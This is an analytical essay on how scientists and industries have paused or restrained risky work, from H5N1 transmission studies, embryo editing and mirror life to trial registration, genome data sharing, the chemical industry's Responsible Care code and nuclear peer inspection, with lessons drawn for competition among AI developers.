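In 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The researchers wanted to learn which mutations might make it spread more easily between people, partly so that health officials could look for them in wild viruses. Critics feared that the new strains could escape, or that somebody could use the papers to make a weapon.

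The US government, on the advice of a biosecurity board, asked *Nature* and *Science* on December 20, 2011, to publish the main conclusions of the two studies without the details that would let others repeat them (Scientific American, *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research*, 2012). A month later, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause. Grady's *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (2012) described such suspensions as almost unheard of. The only earlier one in American biomedicine was the recombinant DNA moratorium of the 1970s.

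The letter, which The Independent quoted, limited the pause to research that could produce H5N1 viruses able to spread more easily among mammals, and the stated purpose was to give governments and organizations time to find solutions. The researchers also had a defensive motive. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* reports that Fouchier acknowledged their concern that a government might stop the work and said, "It's a pity that it has come to this." Later in 2012, the leading researchers, who had already decided that the work should continue, argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* that it was essential for pandemic preparedness. They described the pause as time to explain the work's benefits and safety measures.

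The dispute over publication ended first. The advisory board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and both studies had appeared in full by the end of June. The journals had kept the details out of print for about six months. Partnership on AI's *What the AI Community Can Learn From Sneezing Ferrets* (2020) discussed the episode as part of work on publication norms for AI.

The researchers extended their pause to about a year. In January 2013, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues declared it over in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, because some countries had met its aims and others were close. They told colleagues not to restart the work in countries that had yet to set conditions for it, including the United States, or with American funding elsewhere. This left much of the decision to the funder, since an NIH institute had funded both ferret studies. The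 next month, the American health department published criteria for funding such experiments.

Laboratory accidents then led the US government to take more control of the decision. In summer 2014, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that some of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1. That October, the White House halted new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new or stronger abilities. The halt covered work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more able to spread among them through the air. The government asked researchers with existing grants to stop voluntarily. In December 2017, it replaced the halt with a review of each risky proposal before funding. The reviewers let both Fouchier and Kawaoka resume,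 but the public learned of this only when *Science* reported it in 2019.

A broader oversight policy from 2024 was about to take effect in May 2025 when President Trump ordered a replacement. That September, Reason (2025) reported that the order's deadlines had passed without a new policy and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky research on viruses. The replacement came in July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for the most dangerous research unless the benefits are commensurate with the risks, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency. Everyone involved, from researchers to funding agencies, must attest that a project falls outside the prohibited categories. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the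 agency's director calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

The policy also defines dangerous research by its possible consequences, whereas earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*). Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists increased transmissibility and altered host range among those consequences, so the policy appears to cover experiments like those of 2011. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could weaken the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The same article reports that privately funded researchers may also face new oversight, but the main sanction is still the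 loss of federal money.

Control therefore passed from the researchers, who in 2012 decided what to pause, for how long and when to resume, to the government, which by 2026 decided which experiments it would fund at all. One likely reason is that flu researchers never developed a norm against the experiments themselves. The signatories expected one another to wait, but they thought the work should go on, so they had no reason of their own to hold back once governments had set conditions. The government can enforce its rules for longer, but it has changed them in 2014, 2017, 2024 and 2026, and scientists who disagree with the latest version may wait for the next one.

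### Embryo editing: a rule without anyone to report to

CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA, made it fairly easy to edit a human embryo. A child born from an edited embryo carries the changes and can pass them on, so the practice is called heritable genome editing. In December 2015, the organizers of an international summit in Washington said that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that a given use was appropriate. They supported laboratory research on embryos that would not lead to a pregnancy. The statement clearly opposed clinical use for the time being, but it left the conditions for allowing it unclear and gave nobody the job of judging whether they had been met. In 2017, the US National Academies added that clinical trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases under strict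 oversight, and some critics thought this had loosened the norm.

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced at the second international summit on human genome editing that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. The edits were meant to make the girls resistant to HIV, according to *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). The girls did not need this protection at birth, because fertility clinics already had ways to keep a father with HIV from infecting his children.

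Several American scientists had known of the project, but none of them made it public. In April 2018, He Jiankui told Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, about a pregnancy, according to emails obtained by the Associated Press. Mello replied that the experiment put the child's health at risk and asked not to hear more about it, but he remained an adviser to He Jiankui's company until after the news broke. Stephen Quake, in whose Stanford laboratory He Jiankui had once worked, also heard about the pregnancy and had urged him to get ethical approval. Matthew Porteus, another Stanford scientist, had told him not to go ahead. A review by Stanford concluded that its researchers had taken no part in the work and had raised concerns.

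Pollack's private objection was enough to make Berg pause, but private objections to He Jiankui's experiment in 2018 failed because he disagreed with them and could continue without the objectors' help. His critics had a norm against the experiment but no comparable norm for responding when someone broke it, and scientists normally keep colleagues' unpublished plans confidential. There was also no obvious international body to tell. In 2020, an international commission of scientific academies recommended creating one.

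He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019, but the serious punishment came from the state. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practicing medicine illegally. It gave two colleagues shorter sentences. China later made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), a summary of a talk by the Stanford law professor Hank Greely, reports that He Jiankui is out of prison and continues gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government. His sentence probably deters others who work under similar laws, but it came too late to protect the children born from the embryos he edited.

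In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on clinical use of human germline editing. BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline* explains that they wanted an international agreement to hold back unless certain conditions were met, not a permanent ban. They suggested an initial moratorium of about five years, after which a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, examined the case openly and had broad agreement at home. The NIH's director backed the call.

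The organizers of Asilomar split over the call for a moratorium. Berg signed it, but Baltimore, who had chaired the 2015 summit, argued that a fixed halt was too inflexible for a fast-moving science. Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR editing, did not sign and said the call largely repeated what scientists had been saying for years. Others pointed out that a voluntary moratorium would not stop someone willing to ignore the existing norm. A plain rule would still have made it harder for He Jiankui to present his work as meeting the conditions, and easier for those who knew about it to justify speaking up.

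In May 2025, three organizations representing scientists and companies in gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable genome editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) describes such editing as far too risky and ethically fraught for clinical use. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* notes that the call has no legal force. However, Flinn's *Gene Therapy Organizations Call for 10-Year Ban on Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) reports that the United States, Europe and much of the world already ban the practice. The American ban depends on a clause in spending bills that keeps the drug regulator from considering such trials, so Congress has to keep renewing it.

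Most of the companies behind the call would give up little by following it, because they treat people who have already been born and make changes that the patients' children do not inherit. Another scandal could damage public trust in their treatments, a shared downside of the kind that Askell and colleagues thought would favor cooperation.

Other companies want to use edited embryos to start pregnancies. MIT Technology Review reported in October 2025 that Preventive, an American company, had raised about $30 million to study how to edit embryos safely. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes Origin Genomics, a New York startup that is using cells to test its technology for repairing disease-causing genes. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) responded to such efforts by repeating the call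 for a moratorium. The startups' research does not itself breach a ban on pregnancies, but if it succeeds, their investors will have a reason to press for a change in the law.

So far, the technical evidence supports waiting. In June 2026, ISCT highlighted research in which a newer method, base editing, corrected some mutations in human embryos but created others. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, also argue that there is little medical need and that the ethical questions are unresolved. Better tools could resolve the safety concerns within the moratorium's ten years. The case for the moratorium would then depend on arguments about need and values, on which Berg and Baltimore doubted that scientists could agree.

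### Mirror life: researchers who argued against their own goal

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Scientists can already make some mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Nobody can make a mirror cell yet, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) gives an estimate of ten to 30 years before anyone might be able to.

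In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met and chose mirror bacteria as an exciting idea for the US National Science Foundation to fund, according to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026). "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells who was there. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells and deploy them safely, and that agencies in China and Europe paid for related work.

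Chemists had warned about mirror organisms as early as 1992, but few people took the danger seriously while the technology seemed remote. Ornes reports that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. Chemists and cell biologists did not realize how far each other's fields had advanced. The alarm came largely from outside the group. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist funded by Open Philanthropy, became worried and took the problem to the microbiologist David Relman in February 2022. Relman asked leading immunologists and ecologists to find a flaw in the argument, and none could. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, joined a larger group that tried to disprove the danger and ended up convinced of it.

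In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). The group included researchers who had a long-term goal of creating mirror bacteria, and most of the group had initially been skeptical that doing so was dangerous.

- Immune systems recognize invaders largely through molecules of a particular handedness, so they might fail to notice or fight mirror bacteria in people, animals and plants.
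- Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many other predators might not be able to eat them.
- Mirror bacteria could still find food, because some nutrients have no handedness and are common enough for bacteria to grow on.
- Drugs and resistant crops could protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

The group recommends that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. It asks funders not to support such work, and it wants to block some earlier steps, such as making a complete mirror genome. It proposes no new limits on most research into mirror molecules.

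Asilomar had let most experiments continue under stricter containment, but Adamala and colleagues reject this solution for mirror bacteria. Accidents happen even in the most secure laboratories, and someone who obtained a deliberately weakened strain could fairly easily remove its weaknesses. The method for making it would also spread. The risk might therefore remain even if every laboratory that created mirror bacteria handled them carefully, so the group wants a ban on making them.

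### Where agreement on mirror life stands

The warning led to a series of meetings. In February 2025, researchers and others at a fiftieth-anniversary conference near Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that the risks are not severe. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* (2025) explains that a statement at the conference needed the support of only 10% of attendees, so acceptance alone is weak evidence that most attendees agreed. Meetings followed at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, and a workshop took place at the US National Academies later that month. Organizers planned another international meeting in Singapore for autumn 2026.

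Institutions have moved toward restricting mirror-life research, some faster than others. According to Ornes, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other major philanthropies will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe, and UNESCO has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) describes the dangers and quotes the scientists' recommendation, but does not propose a ban of its own. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers suggested a global forum to define "red lines", according to United Nations University. In February 2026, Ireland found no sign that major scientific bodies were about to impose a moratorium. BBC Science Focus's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* reports that no group is known to be working on a mirror organism.

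Some of this activity has a common origin, so the number of meetings and statements overstates how many people have reached the same conclusion independently. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that signatories of the warning helped found, has organized meetings and staffs an international working group that will recommend policies to governments. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* lists four co-chairs, two of whom signed the 2024 warning. The other two lead the European Research Council and a network of national academies, though, so the group has influence well beyond the original authors.

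A poll at a workshop in October 2025 found much less agreement than the public statements suggest. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’* describes the participants as professionals who would conduct or regulate such research. Asked whether to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, 27% said yes, 31% said no and 42% were unsure. But 80% thought governments should already be considering rules. One workshop can't represent the whole field, but these answers make it hard to accept Glass and others' claim that nearly everyone agrees.

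Some scientists doubt the danger. In BBC Science Focus, the biochemist David Perrin points to animal studies in which short chains of mirror amino acids provoked strong immune responses, and argues that some common antibiotics should still work. Others note that immune systems already recognize certain sugars in both left- and right-handed forms. Researchers can test some of these claims with mirror molecules, without building an organism. Ireland reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy institute, has listed such experiments and is offering grants.

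The most practical disagreement concerns the mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the structure that makes proteins in cells. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly easy. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror molecules, thinks that mirror ribosomes could produce useful drugs more efficiently and that they are still far from a living cell. Zhu has more to lose from such a limit than most of its supporters, but he also knows the chemistry well, so his objection deserves more weight than a purely self-interested one.

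### Why it is easier to stop early

The dispute over mirror ribosomes suggests that timing matters because limits are easier to agree on before anyone wants to do the work. Researchers agree more about mirror bacteria, which no one can make and no product requires, than about mirror ribosomes, which some laboratories want to build for other reasons. If only the danger mattered, people who accepted the argument against mirror bacteria should have agreed easily on how close research could safely come to making them.

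Most of the signatories also gave up little by forgoing mirror bacteria. They could go on studying synthetic cells and mirror molecules, and Adamala and colleagues argue that companies can obtain the likely benefits in other ways. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two researchers who had devoted much of their careers to synthetic cells explain why they oppose making mirror cells. Fouchier and Kawaoka had no such substitute, and a permanent halt would have ended a line of research that they considered essential, after they had trained staff and produced famous results. Embryo-editing startups now have investors to satisfy.

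People may also judge a project's risks more honestly before they have invested in it, as Pollack recognized. The researchers who changed their minds about mirror life did so before they had results to defend, though some had received grants and so still had some temptation to play down the risks.

Acting early means acting on weak evidence. Nobody has seen how a mirror bacterium behaves, so skeptics can call the warning speculative. Sebastian Oehm, a signatory whose company works with mirror proteins, replied in BBC Science Focus that waiting could leave nothing to discuss, because researchers would already have done the work. Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues describe one way to manage this problem in *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*. Two synthetic biologists met roughly every three months with a philosopher and two ethicists to discuss their laboratories' work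 and where it might lead. Regular decision points like these would let researchers continue while evidence accumulates, but require them to stop at stages agreed in advance and decide how to proceed.

AI companies would give up more in a general halt now than biologists would by heeding the mirror-life warning, but the companies could still act early on particular techniques that no product depends on yet.

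### Comparing the cases

The ratings in the table are judgments from the evidence above.

| | Influenza | Embryo editing | Mirror life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few specialized laboratories; 39 researchers signed the pause | Potentially many, because fertility clinics and editing tools are widespread | No known project to build an organism; more laboratories work on parts |
| Clarity of the line | Fairly clear in 2012; broader and more disputed since | Clear: no pregnancy with an edited embryo | Clear for living organisms; disputed for ribosomes |
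| Ease of detection | Hard from outside, though grants and papers reveal much of the work | Hard until someone announces a birth | Possibly easier, since the work needs large investments and unusual materials |
| Commercial interest | Low | Growing | Low for organisms, higher for mirror molecules |
| Gatekeepers | Government funders, and journals for a short time | National regulators and clinics; no worldwide body | Funders, several of which already refuse |
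| Position in late 2026 | US ban on federal funding for the most dangerous work | Bans in many countries; calls for a ten-year global halt | Wide but incomplete support for not creating organisms; no binding global rule |

Embryo editing had the clearest limit but also the best-known breach, so a clear limit is not enough when one determined person can act in secret. A pause in influenza research was easy to organize because the field had few actors and a powerful funder, but the researchers wanted to resume. Limits on mirror-life research have several advantages, including some prospect of catching violators. Adamala and colleagues suggest monitoring purchases of the special chemicals that go into mirror DNA, and Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror organisms. But detecting an organism after its release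 could be too late, so monitoring the earlier steps matters more.

### What a few chosen cases cannot prove

Three cases are too few to show which of the factors in the table matter. Mirror life attracts little commercial interest, no projects are active and funders have cooperated, and any of these might explain the restraint so far. The most important reason may be that no one can yet build a mirror organism. Until someone can, the norm will not be tested as He Jiankui tested the one on embryo editing.

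The choice of cases also biases the picture. These episodes are famous because somebody raised an alarm in public. If researchers in a field quietly dropped a dangerous idea, or never noticed the danger, there would be little record of it. Violations can also go unrecorded. The world learned about the edited twins because their creator wanted recognition, and someone who wanted to avoid attention might have kept the births secret. The lack of other announcements therefore doesn't mean that everyone else has complied.

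Outcomes are hard to interpret as well, because a few decades without a disaster could mean that the fears were exaggerated, the precautions worked or the researchers were lucky. *Mirror Life*, an essay on the debate, summarizes the view of the biotechnology writer Alexander Titus that imagined disasters have repeatedly led to calls for bans but "never arrived". This is a fair warning against treating every alarm as correct, but a disaster with a 5% chance of happening will usually not happen even without precautions, and effective precautions make it less likely still.

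## Statistical studies of competition and rule-keeping in science and industry

Statistical studies can cover thousands of ordinary projects and companies, so they depend less on famous episodes than case histories do. Economists and medical researchers have used them to study whether racing makes work worse and what makes scientists and companies follow rules.

### Does racing lower quality?

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, tested whether competition to publish first lowers the quality of work in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Structural biologists usually grow crystals of a protein, record how the crystals scatter X-rays, and fit a model to the data. The field is secretive, so a team often doesn't know that another is about to publish the same structure. Hill and Stein used three measures to study 20,434 entries in the Protein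 Data Bank, a public archive, each of them the first structure of its protein.

- **Importance.** They predicted how often other scientists would cite each structure, using only facts available beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction is rough and explains about 18% of the variation in citation rankings.
- **Quality.** They combined the level of detail in the X-ray data, the model's fit to data that the scientists had held back for checking, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone. None of these depends on a reviewer's opinion.
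- **Time.** They counted from the X-ray experiment to the day the team deposited the structure. This leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which can be the longest step.

Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted importance with those at the 10th. The more important structures were about 60% more likely to be in a late-stage race between teams. On average, scientists finished these structures about two and a half months faster, and the structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

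Important proteins may be harder to solve, but this does not seem to explain the whole quality gap. Larger proteins are usually more difficult, yet adjusting for size reduced the gap by only about 10%. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein examined structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that aim to map many kinds of protein and care less about publishing first. These groups published only about a fifth of their structures in journals, while other scientists published more than four-fifths. If hidden difficulty explained the whole gap, the gap should have been just as large for these groups, but it was much smaller. They also spent slightly more time, not less, on important proteins. The difference between the two kinds of team suggests that competition lowers the quality of important structures by about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a structure from the middle of the ranking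 to about the 34th percentile.

This is good evidence of cause, though not as good as a randomized experiment. It relies on the assumption that hidden difficulty rises with importance equally for both kinds of team, but the genomics groups tended to choose simpler proteins. Hill and Stein therefore added a survey experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having promising early results. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same problem expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they were probably alone. The group told of a rival also planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in other sciences gave similar answers. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiment shows that competition changed their plans, but only about one in ten of the structural biologists responded to the survey, and people don't always do what they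 plan.

Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again, usually from scratch. On average, the best version appeared about four years after the first, and Hill and Stein put the total cost of the repeated work since 1971 at $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. An AI company can also fix a flawed model, but it can't undo harm that the model has already caused. The scientists hurried to win citations and jobs. AI companies also compete for revenue and investment, so they are probably under more pressure. On the other hand, a protein structure earns its makers credit even if it is somewhat blurry, whereas customers may quickly abandon an AI model that doesn't work. Competition could therefore improve the qualities that customers notice while reducing the time spent on those they can't see, including many kinds of safety.

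Structural biologists once had a norm that prevented much of this rushing. A team that had grown crystals of a protein would announce it, and other teams usually let that team finish the structure. Teams could therefore compete over the uncertain first step and then take their time over the careful work. According to Hill and Stein, the norm became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. AI developers would find such a norm even harder to keep, because they all want to build roughly the same product.

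### What scientists lose by coming second

The pressure to rush depends on how much a team loses by finishing second. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this using 1,611 races in which two or more teams had deposited the same protein structure before any of them could see a rival's. On average, the losing papers were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received 21% fewer citations. The races were far from winner-take-all, since the loser still received about 44% of the two papers' combined citations.

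Structural biologists overestimated both the chance of losing and the harm it did. The table compares the answers of 822 of them with the archive's records.

| | What scientists expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of publishing after being scooped | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% |

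Race results were hard to predict, though not random, and obscure laboratories sometimes beat famous ones, so the estimated losses are probably close to the true effect of coming second. The comparison with scientists' expectations is a little less certain, because the survey described a hypothetical case that didn't match every race in the data.

Askell and colleagues suggested correcting mistaken beliefs to make cooperation easier, and beliefs in this field were badly wrong. AI executives may be right about how much they would lose by coming second, but if they also overestimate it, better information could make the race less intense without any agreement.

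Journals can also reduce the loss itself. *eLife* and the PLOS journals offer "scoop protection", which means they will consider a paper even if a rival has recently published the same finding. This could matter a great deal, because Hill and Stein found that most of the loss came from ending up in a less prominent journal. Scooped papers received only about 4% fewer citations than winning papers in the same journal.

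Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021), in *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help*, modeled the effects of scoop protection and other reforms. Their simulated scientists choose how much data to collect, and the strategies of successful scientists spread. When being first brings a large reward, small, unreliable studies become more common. Scoop protection weakens this trend. Making studies harder to start also weakens it, because running many quick studies becomes less rewarding. In the model, faster journal decisions could backfire by encouraging lower-quality work. The model shows that the argument for scoop protection is coherent, but not how large the benefit would be. Some direct evidence comes from a laboratory game in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (2019), in which Tiokhin and Derex had players gather data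 before guessing the answer to a question. Players who faced competitors gathered less data and guessed less accurately.

A journal editor can give the runner-up nearly equal credit, but AI companies have no equivalent. Their customers divide most of the reward and have little reason to divide it evenly. A large buyer such as a government could come closest to the editor's role by promising contracts to several developers that meet a safety standard, instead of to the first one with a capable product.

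### When medical journals demanded registration

Drug companies and academics used to be able to run a clinical trial and not report it if they disliked the result, or measure many outcomes and report only the favorable ones. Registration makes both practices easier to detect, because researchers enter the trial in a public database before it begins and name its primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment.

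A 1997 American law required registration of some clinical trials, but many companies ignored it. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its members' journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet* and *JAMA*, would not publish a trial that started enrolling patients after July 1, 2005, unless the researchers had registered it first. Researchers had until September 13 to register trials already under way. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the American government's registry, rose from 13,153 to 22,714. By April 2007, it exceeded 40,000.

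There was no comparison group, but the rise at the deadline was so sharp that the rule very likely caused most of it. The editors succeeded where the law had failed because publication in a leading journal helps to sell a drug or make a career, and sponsors who did not register risked being unable to publish there later.

Getting researchers to register honestly and on time proved harder. Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues examined 323 trials that leading medical journals published in 2008. They found no registration for 28%, and researchers had registered another 14% only after the trial finished. Fewer than half, 147 trials, had a timely registration with a clear primary outcome, and in 31% of those the published outcome differed in some way from the registered one. The team could judge the effect of the change in 23 cases, and in 19 it favored a statistically significant result. Late registration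 persisted. Among sampled trials published in 2018 that had a checkable registration date, researchers had registered only about four in ten before enrolling the first patient.

Editors were also reluctant to act on violations in trials they had published. In 2015 and early 2016, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared every new trial in five leading journals with its registration or protocol. They found misreported outcomes in 58 of 67 trials and wrote to the journal about each one. The journals published only 23 of the letters, and two of the five published none.

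Registration may still have led researchers to report their results more honestly. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit on their primary outcome. From 2000, when researchers began registering these trials, only 2 of 25 did. Standard treatments and other things also changed around 2000, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

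Editors could check in seconds whether a trial had a registration number, but comparing its reported outcomes with the registered ones took hours and could lead to an argument with the authors. The rule worked best where compliance was easiest to check. If AI companies had to publish a safety plan before training a model, many would probably publish one but fewer would follow it closely. Frontier developers can ignore journals, so the nearest equivalents of editors are the businesses and governments they depend on, such as large customers, insurers and cloud providers. Few of these are as indifferent to profit as medical journals aim to be.

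### How funders made genome laboratories share

The Human Genome Project, an international public effort to read all of human DNA, faced the opposite problem, because its leaders wanted scientists to publish faster. A laboratory that kept its sequences private for a few months could look for important genes before anyone else, or patent them. In February 1996, the leaders of the main sequencing laboratories and their funders met in Bermuda and agreed to release stretches of more than 1,000 DNA letters automatically, preferably daily, and to put the finished sequence in the public domain immediately.

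Rapid release required a large sacrifice from the laboratories, which gave away data before they had written a paper about it. The funders made the sacrifice easier to accept by imposing it on everyone. NIH and Britain's Wellcome Trust, which together paid for most of the work, made rapid release a condition of their funding. They also put pressure on other countries. Germany's program had planned to give companies early access to its data but dropped the plan when it risked exclusion from the international project. Violations were easy to notice because everyone could see how much sequence each laboratory was adding to the public databases.

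There was no comparable project without the Bermuda rule, so we can't tell how much the laboratories would have shared voluntarily. Some of the leading scientists, including John Sulston in Britain and Robert Waterston in the United States, already believed in daily release and had practiced it with a worm's genome. The funders probably mattered most for the less enthusiastic laboratories.

There is better evidence that openness was useful. The private company Celera joined the race in 1998 and did not follow the Bermuda rules. For up to two years, it restricted the use of some genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. The economist Heidi Williams compared these with genes that were public from the start and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30%. The funders could not enforce the rules on Celera because it had private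 investors and did not need their grants. Its entry pushed the public project to produce a rough draft first, in 2000, and the finished version only in 2003.

Frontier AI developers are mostly in Celera's position. Their investors could demand that they share safety findings, but investors usually want a company to keep valuable knowledge to itself. The Bermuda rules are also a poor model for information that could help someone misuse AI, since a laboratory can't take back what it releases each day. The rules are better suited to reports of accidents and failures, especially if a funder or government requires the same reports from everyone.

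### An industry code without penalties

Journals and funders can withhold publication or money from scientists. A trade association often has less power over its members. One of the best-studied examples is Responsible Care, a code that the main American chemical association created in 1989, after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of companies that had nothing to do with it. Industry polls found that most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

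Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, accidents and relations with neighbors, but the code set no targets for how much pollution they should cut. Companies assessed themselves. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the main study the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether this was enough. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American plants must report their emissions of many toxic chemicals, and King and Lenox added up 246 of these, weighted by toxicity so that a pound of the most toxic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They compared each plant's total with what would be expected from its size and branch of the industry, so that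 a large paint factory would not look worse just because of its size.

Companies that joined the code tended to be dirtier than others in the same business. After joining, they did not clean up faster than non-members, and in the simpler comparisons they improved significantly more slowly. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but they still found no sign of a benefit. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised large reductions that the code did not cause.

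Cause is hard to establish because companies chose whether to join. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address the first problem by using features of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Their method works only if those features don't affect the plant's pollution in any other way, which nobody can fully check. Still, researchers using two different approaches did not find that the code reduced pollution.

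The same two economists found in a separate study that membership reduced accidents by about two-thirds. If both results are right, companies followed the parts of the code that protected them. An explosion destroys equipment, kills employees and makes the news, while routine emissions cost the company little and are hard for neighbors to notice. AI companies might likewise work hard to prevent failures that would embarrass them and neglect harms that are hard to trace to a particular model.

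The code also improved the industry's standing. Barnett and King found that it reduced the damage that one participant's troubles did to the rest of the industry. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, King reported that Responsible Care had raised chemical companies' stock prices by easing public concern, and that members had since become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. A better reputation can reward real improvement. But companies created the code because they feared the public, so if it calms the public before they have improved, they have less reason to improve.

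In 2005, the association began to require independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. Apparently it had decided that self-assessment was not enough. King and Lenox had recommended penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who can see what a company is doing and don't compete with it. They could do their study only because American law required chemical plants to publish their emissions. There is no comparable public record of how carefully AI companies work, which also makes it harder to judge whether they keep their safety promises.

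### Nuclear operators that inspect each other

American nuclear operators built a much tougher system. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Few people elsewhere knew or cared which utility ran it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped licensing new reactors for almost a year, and operators realized that another accident at any plant could shut down the others. American law also requires all of them to help pay for a major accident at any reactor. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the period *Hostages of Each Other*.

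By the end of 1979, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspection teams include experienced staff borrowed from other plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. INPO grades each plant, and at private meetings its president tells the chief executives how their plants compare. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs. If an operator resists, INPO can turn to the NRC. It rarely needed to, because every executive knew that it could. King and Lenox report that INPO twice showed the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

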